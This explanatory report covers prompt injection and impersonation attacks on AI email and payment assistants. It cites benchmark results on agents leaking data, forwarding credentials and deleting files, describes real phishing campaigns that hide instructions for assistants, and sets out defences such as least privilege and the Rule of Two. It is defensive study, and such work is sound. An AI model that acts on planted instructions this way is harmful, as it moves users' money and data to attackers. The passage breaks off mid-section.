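# Safeguards for AI assistants that receive messages from known contacts, other agents and outside sources

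## Why a message from a known contact is a security question

An AI assistant, also called an agent, is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as searching a mailbox, editing a spreadsheet, booking a meeting or starting a payment. Its user is the person it works for, and it acts with that person's authority. Much of what the assistant reads comes from other people, including the user's contacts. A contact is a person or organisation the user already deals with, such as a client or supplier, who has no authority over the assistant. The assistant also receives messages, results and requests from peer agents, which are other AI agents.

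Anyone who can get text in front of an assistant can try to steer it, and a familiar name makes that easier. Fraudsters were exploiting familiar names before assistants existed. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive, colleague or supplier, or takes over that person's account, and persuades an employee to send money to the wrong place. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put losses from it at $3 billion in 2025, second only to investment fraud among the crime types it lists. An employee has at least some chance of finding the message odd and calling to check. An assistant connected to the same mailbox receives the same messages and may already have the tools to change an account number or order a payment.

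### How text becomes action

A language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the tokens before it. The rest of an assistant is ordinary software that runs the model. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. A controlling program builds the model's context (the text it works from) out of the user's prompts, the earlier conversation, and any previous tool calls and their results. The model continues that text. If the continuation is a tool call, the program executes it, adds the result to the context and runs the model again.

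Suppose a user asks what mail came in overnight. The context holds the developer's standing instructions and the user's question. The model calls a tool to fetch unread mail, and the program adds twelve messages from twelve senders to the context. The model's next tool call now depends on all of this text. Some senders may be more trustworthy than others, but *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) notes that everything ends up in a single token sequence that passes through the same layers of the network.

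A channel is the route by which text reaches the assistant, such as the user's own chat, email, a shared workspace, a web page or a tool result. Text from outside the user's own channel is normally untrusted input, which may inform the assistant but may not by itself authorise an action. "Untrusted" describes what the text is allowed to do, not whether the sender is trustworthy, so it also applies to an email from the user's oldest colleague. The label matters most before a consequential action, which is a tool call that sends data out, moves money, changes access or is hard to undo.

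### Why the model does not keep instructions apart from data

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an assistant reads, to make it do something the user did not ask for. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line of text in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does. The candidate needs no access to the system itself, because the system reads the CV. A model may ignore a planted instruction, but a successful attack can have much more serious effects than this one. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists unauthorised use of tools, theft of protected data, distorted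 reasoning or output, and exhaustion of the system's resources.

Earlier systems had this kind of problem too. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the exchange. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that this was fixed only when the telephone switch was redesigned and commands moved to a separate channel. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's entry separately, so the database can never interpret the entry as a command.

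David C argues that this remedy has no counterpart in a language model. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, so engineers can enforce a boundary between them. A language model has no such distinction and only predicts the next token. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection, and prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In older security writing, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them on that party's behalf.

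Developers wrap each part of the context in role tags, which label it as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and they train models to give the labels different weight. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to rank instructions in the order system, developer, user, tool. But training doesn't guarantee that a model will always follow this ranking. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore treats delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice, but not as a hard security boundary.

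Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how far the labels register inside models. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages of web text wrapped in different role tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. They then put tool tags around the user-written text in 200 real conversations. If the tags had determined how the models represented that text, the probes would have classed it as tool output. Across four models, the probes still gave it a 76 to 88 percent probability of being user text, because its user-like style outweighed the tag.

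The same researchers tested whether this affects behaviour. They made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a private file while it summarised a web page, keeping the planted command constant and varying the words around it. The attack success rate (the share of test attacks in which the assistant completes the harmful action) was 2 percent among the attempts that the probes rated least user-like and 70 percent among those rated most user-like. Simply stating that the text came from the user helped raise the rating, so it is risky to rely on an assistant to work out from a message who wrote it.

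These probes covered four modest-sized models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Current models look more secure, but only against crude attacks. In another experiment by Ye and colleagues, on six OpenAI models from 2025, an ordinary planted command succeeded at most 2 percent of the time on five of the six. When the researchers added text in the style of the model's own reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56 and 70 percent on all six. They suggest that a model can resist a planted command either because it recognizes the command's source or because the command resembles attacks from its training. They think most present resistance is of the second kind, which gives little protection against new kinds of attack.

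In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that probes could tell instructions from data even when the content and format changed, so the model does represent the distinction somewhere. But finding it there did not show which change to the model's internal state would alter its next action. It is therefore still unclear whether the model fails to register the source of a text or fails to act on it. Designers need not wait for the answer, because in either case a correct label on a message does not guarantee what the model will do with it.

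OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks using planted instructions increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by pretext. It reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email opens with a pleasantry, refers to materials that the recipient supposedly raised at "last Thursday's sync", and lists some believable tasks for the human resources department. It then claims that the recipient's assistant has full authorisation to look up an employee's details and submit them to an outside address. Almost nothing in the email would look strange coming from a colleague. In testing, it worked half the time when the user had asked for thorough research on the day's emails.

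### Three questions behind one name

A message from a known contact raises three separate questions: whether that person sent it, whether that person may direct the assistant, and whether the content is true. A reader who sees a known name is tempted to settle all three at once, but the answer to any one can be no even when the answer to the other two is yes.

The simplest way to fake a message's authorship is to use someone else's name. An email's sender chooses the display name, and a domain can differ from the real one by a single letter. Industrial Cyber's *FBI warns of criminal hackers using BEC tactics* quotes an FBI notice about criminals who imitated the email domains of real US companies, used the names of current or former employees and placed bulk orders with vendors. Those employees had no part in the orders, which might have been legitimate if they had really placed them.

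A hijacked account is harder to spot. IC3's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) describes a scam that criminals frequently carry out by taking over legitimate accounts, through social engineering or by breaking in. The sender's address is then correct because the message came from the real mailbox. The intruder can also read years of correspondence, copy the owner's tone and reply within an existing thread. Confirming that a message came from someone's account therefore doesn't prove that the person sent it.

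A message can contain instructions that lack authority even when there is no doubt about who sent it. Suppose an honest colleague forwards the user a market report from outside the firm because it looks useful, and somebody has hidden instructions to AI assistants in the report. The colleague may have described the report accurately, but the instructions come from whoever wrote them into the document, and forwarding the report gives that person no additional authority.

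Leading developers draw this line in their published rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, recognises three kinds of principal, or party whose instructions carry weight: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Other people, other AI agents, documents, search results and tool results normally fall outside this group. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, but decide what to do based on its principals' guidance. OpenAI similarly describes instructions as coming from sources such as itself, developers and users. Neither company lists a user's correspondents. A user can tell the assistant to do whatever a certain colleague asks about the office move, and the colleague's requests on that subject then carry weight because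 the user has authorised them.

A written rule cannot ensure that an assistant will apply it to a live inbox. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave assistants working email and chat accounts for two weeks. They saw cases of owner impersonation and cases where assistants complied with people who were not the owner.

A message can be wrong even when its sender is genuine and acting in good faith. A supplier's longtime bookkeeper may copy an account number from an old template, or pass on something a fraudster said the day before. The message may contain no instructions, only a false statement. Anthropic's rules separate how far Claude should believe a source from whether it should obey it. Claude may reasonably rely on the output of a well-established programming tool and be sceptical of an unreliable website, but it should treat any instructions in either as information.

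### The supplier's new bank details

The following case is invented, but its details are ordinary. A finance manager has an assistant that can read the manager's mail, send mail on the manager's behalf, edit the firm's supplier records, and ask a payments agent to make payments. The payments agent is a peer agent, a separate AI system that acts on payment requests. The manager has asked the assistant to deal with routine supplier mail and has not mentioned changes of bank details.

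An email arrives in an existing thread about an open invoice. It shows the name and address of a supplier contact the manager has corresponded with for many years. The writer, who may not be the contact, says the supplier has moved to another bank, gives the new account details and asks the firm to use them for this invoice and later ones. The tone and signature match earlier messages. The email contains no hidden text and does not mention an assistant. The manager has not yet seen it.

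An email like this one may come from a supplier that has changed banks or from a thief. Prince George's County's *Business Email Compromise*, a page for local firms in Maryland, lists vendor emails asking for payment to a new account as a common example of the fraud. In 2017, IC3's *Business E-mail Compromise E-mail Account Compromise The 5 Billion Dollar Scam* defined the crime as one aimed at businesses that work with foreign suppliers or regularly pay by wire transfer. From October 2013 to December 2023, IC3 counted 305,033 incidents of business email compromise worldwide, with about $55.5 billion in what it calls exposed losses.

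An email from a known supplier giving a new bank account number has at least four possible explanations. The supplier may have changed banks, a stranger may have forged the sender's name and address, an intruder may be writing from the contact's own mailbox, or the contact may have written the email but given the wrong account number. The wording could be identical in every case, so the assistant can't determine which explanation is true from the text alone.

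The email can also cause harm without containing a planted command. An assistant whose job includes keeping supplier records current could believe the statement "our bank details have changed" and update the record as part of what it understands its task to be. OpenAI analyses such risks in terms of a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the email thread is the source, and the supplier record and the request for payment are both sinks. If the assistant edits the record today, a payment next week can go to the new account even if nobody involved in that payment has read the email.

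### The safeguards in order of construction

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on the present class of language models can offer reliable guarantees. Their guiding principle is to constrain an agent that has taken in untrusted input so that the input cannot trigger a consequential action. The work therefore starts with the system around the model:

1. Limit what the assistant can do, after listing every source that can reach it and every tool it holds.
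2. Establish who sent a message, and by which channel.
3. Keep outside text from acting as an instruction.
4. Track where information came from, using provenance labels: records, kept outside the model, of which sources a piece of data came from.
5. Check requests from peer agents.
6. Ask for confirmation, a pause in which a person or a separate checker approves or refuses a pending action. An effect-bound approval is valid only for the exact action shown, with its exact arguments.
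7. Test the result, including with adaptive attacks, which the tester revises in response to how the system behaves.

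## How much more assistants trust familiar senders

Most email from known contacts is honest. The argument for treating it as untrusted input anyway is that assistants act more readily on text that appears to come from someone familiar, which gives attackers a reason to impersonate those contacts. The fraud figures leave little doubt that attackers do this. How assistants respond is a newer question, and the evidence is more limited than the headline numbers suggest.

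### Success rates by channel

*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants in simulated workplaces. Most of the tests used OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that gained millions of users within weeks of going viral in January 2026. OpenClaw is a framework, the software that runs a model, so the researchers could run different models in it.

They wrote 120 cases across five kinds of work: software engineering, finance, healthcare administration, law and the running of computer infrastructure. Each kind of work had its own workspace of 50 to 60 files and a cast of four or five colleagues. Each case placed hostile text in one of three channels, with 40 cases per channel:

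- Skill files, which the assistant reads as standing operating procedures.
- Emails that appear to come from a trusted colleague, mixed in with 14 to 20 legitimate ones.
- Web pages that the assistant opens in the course of its work.

A case ran as a conversation of 64 turns. For the first 45, the user asked general questions and had the assistant read files. The assistant then met the hostile text while handling mail, notes or other sources, and spent the remaining turns writing reports, checklists and email drafts, any of which could carry a secret or a false value. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the assistant fully completed the harmful action, and they intercepted everything it tried to send out. They ran each case three times and took the majority result. With five models on OpenClaw, and one of the five also on two other frameworks, they report 2,520 trials.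 These are the attack success rates that Wei and colleagues found, in percent:

| Model | Framework | Overall | Web pages | Trusted email | Skill files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenClaw | 40.0 | 20.0 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenClaw | 55.0 | 37.5 | 55.0 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | OpenClaw | 60.8 | 45.0 | 60.0 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | OpenClaw | 67.5 | 52.5 | 67.5 | 82.5 |
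| GPT-5.1 | OpenClaw | 75.0 | 60.0 | 75.0 | 90.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nanobot | 48.6 | 33.3 | 62.5 | 50.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | NemoClaw | 45.8 | 20.8 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| Average of the rows | | 56.1 | 38.4 | 60.5 | 69.4 |

Every model on OpenClaw was most vulnerable to skill files and least vulnerable to web pages, with trusted email in between. The averages in the last row count Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times. Counting each model only once, on OpenClaw, gives averages of 75.5 percent for skill files, 60.5 percent for email and 43.0 percent for web pages, so the order stays the same.

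The ranking of email and skill files depends on the framework. On Nanobot, a lightweight alternative to OpenClaw, email had a higher success rate than skill files. On NemoClaw, Nvidia's version of OpenClaw with added limits on network and file access, the two tied. These comparisons probably rest on fewer cases than the others, because a rate of 33.3 percent is possible with 24 cases but not with 40. If there were 24 per channel, email had 15 successes on Nanobot and skill files had 12. A difference of three cases is too small to show that Nanobot makes email the more dangerous channel, but it is still a reason to repeat a security test after changing frameworks, even if the model stays the same.

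The gap between email and web pages is also weaker evidence about familiar senders than it looks. The emails and web pages differed in content as well as source, and the researchers developed them separately, revising the email attacks through five generations and the web attacks through 23 versions. They didn't test the same emails from strangers. The rates also apply to attacks by someone who knows how the workspace is organised and what the user is working on, and who has had many attempts to improve the text, so they don't show how likely an ordinary hostile email is to work. Developers have also released newer models since.

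Attacks succeeded much more often for some harmful actions than for others. Attempts to leak data succeeded 65 percent of the time against Sonnet 4.6 on OpenClaw and 93 percent against GPT-5.1. Sonnet never forwarded credentials to an unauthorised address or destroyed files, although the benchmark has only about 15 cases of each. GPT-5.1 did each in 60 percent of cases or slightly more.

### What happened when colleagues lost their names

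A smaller experiment by Wei and colleagues comes closer to isolating familiarity. They tested Sonnet 4.6 on eight of the infrastructure cases in which the attacker wants data. Each case had five planted fake secrets, whose appearance in the assistant's output would reveal a leak. In the normal version, the workspace files gave colleagues' names, which matched the senders of the injected emails. In the altered version, the files used only role titles such as "the incident commander". The hostile content and the secrets stayed the same.

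The assistant leaked all 40 secrets when the sender was presented as a named colleague, and 19 when the sender was presented with a role title. The researchers think the assistant looks for the sender among the people it knows from the workspace and treats a match as a form of identity check. If they are right, the check gives very little protection, because it only compares one piece of text with another, and a forger who knows the colleague's name will pass it.

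The result covers one model and one kind of work. The experiment used 40 secrets across eight cases, but an assistant that copies one secret into a report will probably copy the others beside it, so the sample is closer to eight observations than to forty. The labels on the cases also suggest that five of the eight used skill files, which have no email sender to match. If so, the proposed explanation can't account for the whole drop. Perhaps a workspace full of titles gave the assistant less reason to treat its contents as the settled practice of a real team.

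Wei and colleagues conclude that removing names from workspaces substantially reduces the risk of leaks. As a safeguard, this is limited because almost half of the secrets still got out, and an assistant that can't connect a name to a person can't do much office work. The experiment is more useful as a warning that a name can change what an assistant discloses, even though a name doesn't prove who wrote the message.

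Long conversations had a similar effect. In a sample of eight finance cases, attacks against Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 50.0 percent of the time after 10 turns of conversation and 77.5 percent after 64. For GPT-5.1, the rate rose from 75.0 to 95.0 percent. Most of the increase came before turn 40. The researchers think that the assistant gradually absorbs the team's norms and relationships and becomes more willing to follow instructions from sources it has come to trust. They didn't test whether 64 turns of unrelated conversation would also raise the success rate, so length alone may explain part of the increase.

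### Managers, executives and strangers

While developing the email cases, Wei and colleagues noticed that the assistant treated senders differently. It complied most often with a team lead or direct manager, was more careful with the chief financial officer, was suspicious of automated messages, and rejected unknown addresses whatever the message said. The researchers were still changing the emails at that stage, so these observations shouldn't be read as measured rates.

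In one pair of cases, Sonnet 4.6 disclosed configuration data to the treasurer, who was directly responsible for the payment in question, but not to the higher-ranking chief financial officer. The treasurer's email presented the request as a routine check, while the chief financial officer's asked for something broader. Because both the sender and the request differed, either could explain why the model disclosed the data only to the treasurer.

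The researchers think the assistant's trust depends on whether the sender would plausibly make the request. Sensible employees judge messages in much the same way, and this is reasonable when the sender is genuine, but an impostor can exploit it by imitating the right person. For an assistant that behaves this way, a routine message that appears to come from a close colleague may be more dangerous than the urgent messages from the chief executive that many companies warn staff about.

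The rejection of unknown addresses is encouraging. Sonnet 4.6 applied a similar rule to outgoing data, refusing to send anything to addresses outside the workspace's established contacts even when a skill file contained instructions to do so. In preliminary tests, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were significantly more susceptible. The rule also offers no protection when a thief writes from a known contact's hijacked account, as may have happened in the supplier case.

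### Why one false bank-details email failed

The finance cases included an attack much like the supplier's email. In an early version, Wei and colleagues sent a single message in the name of the team's treasurer, the most trusted sender in that workspace, asking for a change to payment settings. The assistant compared the new values with five other records, which matched one another but not the email, and flagged the request as a likely business email compromise.

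In the next version, the email referred the assistant to a file that contained the false values. The assistant compared that file with the other records, found that it alone differed, and rejected it too. The attack worked only when the researchers had put the false account number in five places, including meeting notes and a list of payees, so that the records agreed when the assistant compared them.

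Agreement among records is evidence only to the extent that the records are independent, meaning that whatever made one wrong would not also have made the others wrong. Suppose each of five records has a one in ten chance of containing a thief's account number. If the thief has to corrupt each record separately, and succeeding with one doesn't make succeeding with another more likely, the chance that all five contain the number is one in 100,000. If somebody copied all five from the same email, the chance is still one in ten, but the assistant sees five matching numbers in both cases.

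Records can lose their independence even if no intruder touches the files. An assistant might summarise the supplier's email in its notes, update the supplier record from the notes and draft a payment schedule from the record. A week later it would find three documents that agree, all based on the same email. An invoice attached to the email isn't independent evidence either, nor is an earlier message in the thread if the intruder was already in the mailbox when it was sent. Bank details from a contract signed years ago are better evidence, because whoever wrote this week's email did not supply them.

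Even checking a supplier's new bank details against independent records can't show whether the change is genuine, because a supplier that has really changed banks will also send details that don't match anything on file. A mismatch is a good reason to hold the payment. To find out whether the change is genuine, the firm needs a source outside the correspondence, such as a call to a number it already had.

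Under the benchmark's stated rule, an attacker controls exactly one channel. But someone who can plant a number in meeting notes and payment files, as in the successful version, has more access than an ordinary correspondent. To the extent that the final email cases share this design, the 60.5 percent figure overstates what an outsider can achieve by email alone.

### Statements and commands

Wei and colleagues also compared three web pages that had the same general design and targeted similar data. Two contained instructions to change a record. Sonnet 4.6 checked other sources and refused both times, although in one case its warning repeated the false value. The third page contained no instructions, only a claim that something in the system didn't match, and Sonnet 4.6 included this as a finding in a report addressed to a vice president.

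The researchers conclude that commands trigger the assistant's defences but statements do not. Three web pages and one model are limited evidence for such a general rule. The treasurer's email shows that an assistant can catch false values when it has good records to compare them with, though that email also contained a request. The web pages do show that an assistant can be alert to planted commands and still accept a planted fact. A filter that looks for text giving orders to an AI might therefore fail to flag the supplier's email.

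Similarly, during development of the tests, attacks that slightly altered work the assistant was already doing succeeded far more often than those that asked for something new. In the supplier case, a false update to the record would look like routine work.

### Strangers and real email applications

Strangers can still do harm. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) attacked email assistants that people actually use. Their attacker knows only the victim's email address and can only send mail to it. Ordinary planted commands succeeded in just 4.58 to 8.13 percent of controlled trials. Emails that imitated technical notices from the mail system, so that the harmful step looked like a repair, succeeded in 353 of 480 trials, or 73.54 percent.

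They then tested 63 real applications, varying the model and the email service, for 870 tests in all. They hijacked every application at least once, and the first success took fewer than two attempts on average. The possible results included stealing private mail, sending phishing messages from the victim's account and deleting mail, depending on the application's permissions. The researchers notified 67 vendors, 22 of which acknowledged the risk. The work has led to 16 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

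Wu and colleagues did not compare familiar senders with unfamiliar ones, so their figures can't show how much a known name helps an attacker, but they do show that an attack can succeed without one. The figures also seem to conflict with the observation in the OpenClaw tests that assistants were suspicious of automated messages. The two studies used different models, software and attacks, and the safest conclusion is that such suspicion can't be relied on.

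The defence that worked best was to verify the reported mailbox problem before the assistant acted on it, which follows the same logic as comparing bank records. The researchers added this step in a prototype, and it blocked the attack effectively. The email applications they studied had no such step. Most general-purpose defences failed, and some that checked whether an action fitted the user's task reduced the attack's success rate without dealing with the false premise.

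Letting the assistant act only on mail from known contacts would block many attacks of this kind, and is worth doing where the work allows it. It would also leave the assistant most exposed to hijacked accounts and convincing forgeries, where a familiar name already helps the attacker.

### The same weakness in people

Familiar senders also influence people, and one experiment compared them with strangers, which the assistant studies did not do. For *Social Phishing* (2007), Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues emailed students at Indiana University a link to a site that asked for their university password. Some of the emails appeared to come from a friend, whom the researchers had identified from public social network pages. Others came from a stranger with a university address. In the first group, 72 percent entered their password, compared with 16 percent in the second.

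These percentages can't be compared with the success rates for assistants, because the students were giving up a password and had probably been warned less about phishing in 2005, when the researchers ran the experiment, than people have been now. Future tests of assistants should copy the experiment's design by keeping the message the same, changing only whether the recipient knows the apparent sender, and counting how often the harmful action follows.

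### Campaigns in late 2026

Criminals now combine false familiarity, which they first developed for human readers, with text written for AI. Smalley (2026), in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*, describes a campaign of more than a million emails that Microsoft found in early August. The senders posed as top executives and told accounts payable departments to make payments of nearly $50,000. To be believed, they included a forged email thread between the chief executive and ServiceNow, a business software company. Sublime Security's *Fake W-9 leaves evidence of multiple financial fraud attacks* describes another wholly invented thread, which begins with a message in the name of a ServiceNow executive. Neither campaign depended on an AI assistant, but an assistant that processed the emails would have read the false history along with the request.

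In October, the email security company Barracuda reported a phishing campaign aimed at both people and their AI assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a sample email that looked like ordinary internal correspondence, with the same mailbox shown as sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get through filters that judge mail by the sender's reputation. The email contained a password-protected attachment for the person and hidden text for the assistant. The hidden text could lead the assistant to describe the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

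Another of Barracuda's examples closely resembles the supplier case. An invoice email contained hidden instructions for an assistant to add a false priority task to its summary, requesting a change to a vendor's payment details. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, points out that the request then reaches the employee as the assistant's own recommendation. An employee who would have questioned the email may not question the summary. Whether the hidden text reaches the model depends on how the product extracts and prepares the email.

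Later that month Sublime Security, which also sells email protection, saw a campaign that instructed assistants to act (Trent, 2026, *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*). The emails went mostly to financial controllers and posed as messages from the founders or chief executives of their own companies. They carried invoices for about $88,000 and fabricated reply chains. Hidden text told any assistant reading the email to forward it, with the invoice, to what appears to have been the target company's own accounts payable address. A rule against sending data to unfamiliar addresses might not have stopped this, because the address was internal. The invoice would then have reached accounts payable from a colleague's mailbox, which would have made it look more trustworthy than the original email.

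When Sublime tried the email on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the attack and advised reporting it. None of these accounts describes a real company whose assistant carried out the instruction, so they show what attackers are attempting, not how often it works. Such attempts may also still be a small share of all prompt injection. In an earlier post, *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Sublime Security wrote that almost all the prompt injection it had been seeing was meant to fool security filters. The exception it described used hijacked business accounts and fake reply threads. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* describes attacks on assistants through email as fairly new and changing rapidly.

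Removing hidden text before the model reads an email would help against the October campaigns, but not against a forged conversation in visible text. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* that a fake thread with no hidden text had misled an AI summariser.

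## Listing sources and limiting what the assistant can do

A forged conversation in ordinary visible text gives a filter little to detect. OpenAI makes a similar point about "AI firewalls", which try to sort incoming text into attacks and normal content before an assistant reads it. To stop a well-developed attack, a firewall has to recognise a lie, often without the necessary context. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks, which in web security is "very much a failing grade". If each hostile email independently had a 5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 20 would have a 64 percent chance of at least one success.

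OpenAI plans for an assistant that is sometimes deceived. It compares the assistant to a customer service worker who can give refunds and gift cards. Some customers lie to the worker or make threats, and the employer expects this to work occasionally, so its software limits how much any one customer can receive, whatever the worker believes. OpenAI recommends building the same controls for an assistant that should apply to a person in the same job. Limits that suit a person may still be too loose for an assistant, which can repeat one mistake across hundreds of messages before anyone checks.

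### Pairing sources with actions

Designers can use OpenAI's source-and-sink analysis to find the places that need limits. For the email about restructuring materials that worked half the time in testing, the source was the inbox, where anyone can put text, and the sink was the assistant's ability to submit data to an outside address. Without that ability, the assistant could not have sent out the employee's details, even if it had treated the whole email as true.

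The designer first lists every channel that someone other than the user can write to and every consequential action the assistant can take. The designer then checks whether text from each channel could lead to each action, which means 30 checks for six channels and five actions.

Some channels are easy to miss. A calendar invitation, a file name or a comment in a shared document can contain a stranger's words, and so can notes the assistant made earlier after reading a stranger's email. Some actions are also easy to miss. Many chat apps fetch a preview of any link in a message, and PromptArmor, a security company, points out that the preview makes the same kind of network request as a click. If an attacker gets the assistant to write a link with private data in the address, the preview can send that data to the attacker as soon as the message appears. Willison (2024) described the same risk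 in Slack and noted that apps can turn off previews for the messages they post there.

If an assistant can't perform an action, no message from any channel can trigger it, including channels that nobody thought to list. Blocking a channel protects only against messages from that channel, so most of the limits below apply to actions.

Some pairs need more scrutiny than others. UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides, bases the level of scrutiny on whether an action reaches the outside world and whether anyone can undo it. Disclosing a secret, which can't be undone, therefore needs more scrutiny than deleting a file that can be restored from a backup. The supplier record is harder to classify, because anyone with access can change the account number back in a minute, but a payment made in the meantime may be lost.

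### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", uses "lethal trifecta" to mean the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an assistant that has all three into finding private data and sending it out. Willison advises people who connect their own tools to avoid the combination entirely. All three may come from separate tools that look harmless individually, or from a single tool. For example, a connector for GitHub, the code-sharing site, could read reports that anyone can file, read private code and publish changes.

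Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. It allows an agent at most two of these properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all of them in one session should not run on its own. Meta wants a person to approve the agent's actions, or some other reliable check on them.

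"Change state" is an important addition because it covers payments and edited records. The thief in the supplier case wants money, not data. An assistant that could read mail and change bank details, but not send anything out, would avoid the trifecta and still be able to make the change the thief wants.

An ordinary email assistant breaks both rules by design. Strangers write some of the mail it reads, the mailbox is full of private correspondence, and sending replies is external communication. Meta uses an imaginary "Email-Bot" to show several ways of bringing such an assistant within the rule. The bot could read mail only from trustworthy senders, but then it couldn't help with a new customer's enquiry. It could work without any sensitive data, but then it could do very little with a mailbox. Or it could have a person check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient, which takes up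 that person's time.

Meta gives close friends as an example of trustworthy senders. Accepting messages only from them still lets in hijacked accounts and forwarded documents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body for leading AI developers, also suggests limiting email agents to trusted senders and approved recipients. Both measures reduce the number of people who can attack the assistant.

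Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the power to change state as safe. That combination can do harm even without private data, for example when an assistant can post publicly in its user's name. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the older principle that a program should have only the authority its job needs.

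### Granting only the tools a task needs

Least privilege for an assistant begins with separating permission to read from permission to write. An assistant that summarises overnight mail only needs to read it, so it should have no tool for sending mail or editing records.

Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, because a fooled model will use whatever access it has. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), attacks on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded more than 90 percent of the time when the agents chose each step as they went. Newer models may resist attacks better, but the limits should not depend on that.

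Alhindi (2026) measured the effect of such limits in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*. The agent ran on seL4, a small operating-system kernel that blocks any call to a tool the agent has no permission to use. Alhindi tested it on 249 attack cases in banking and workplace chat, running each case three times. The cases came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent an ordinary task and plants an attacker's instruction in the data it reads.

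Attacks succeeded 48 percent of the time when the agent could use every tool and 7 percent when it could use only the tools its task needed. The model was given the same list of tools both times, so the drop came from blocking calls to the other tools, not from a change in the model's input. Without any attack, the agent completed 68 percent of tasks with every tool and 58 percent with the restricted set. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks, a real loss of that size is quite possible. Some tasks failed because the model tried to use a tool that was listed but blocked.

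Alhindi took the permissions from the benchmark's own solutions, so each task got exactly the tools it needed. A designer who must set permissions before knowing the task will grant more, and more attacks will probably get through. The experiment also used one older model, GPT-4o mini.

Every attack that still succeeded used only tools the task needed. Permission to use a payment tool does not limit whom the agent can pay. About half of these attacks exploited this by naming the attacker as the recipient when the agent had the tool to pay a bill.

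Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, compared limits on tools with checks on their arguments, the values in a call such as a recipient or a file name. These are the results for the larger of their two models, Qwen2.5-7B, with 156 attacks against each defence:

| Limit enforced outside the model | Attacks that reached their goal |
|---|---|
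| None | 86% |
| List of permitted tools | 67% |
| Checks on arguments | 21–22% |
| Permissions tied to the particular task, with a rule on confidential data | 8% |

The list of tools helped far less here than in Alhindi's test, probably because more of the attacks misused tools the agent was allowed to have. The researchers built 33 working variants of their attacks, and a list of tools alone would let 27 through. Simple argument checks would let 18 through and stricter ones 6, so protection also depends on how well the checks are programmed. The model completed 99 percent of its ordinary tasks with or without the strictest permissions.

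The remaining 8 percent all came from one of the 13 tasks, in which the attacker wanted a false statement in a report that the assistant was supposed to write. A check on tools and recipients cannot catch a false statement. The study used small open models and fixed attacks, so its percentages are a better guide to how the defences rank than to the risk in a current product.

Narrow permissions also suit some work badly. The Frontier Model Forum describes granting access for one task and revoking it immediately afterwards as promising, but points out that much of an agent's value lies in recurring jobs. Updating a calendar from the inbox every day, for example, requires standing access to both. Users can do some of the narrowing themselves. The Decoder reported in December 2025 that OpenAI advises giving agents explicit instructions rather than telling them to review the mail and take whatever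 action is needed.

### Dividing the work among several agents

A firm might have one agent handle email and another handle payments, so that neither breaks the Rule of Two. Alhindi built a team of accounts-payable agents this way. One agent read supplier email, others checked invoices, approved payments and made them, and a coordinator kept the bank's list of payees. Each agent followed the rule, but the team as a whole broke it because text from the inbox could pass from agent to agent until it reached one that could act.

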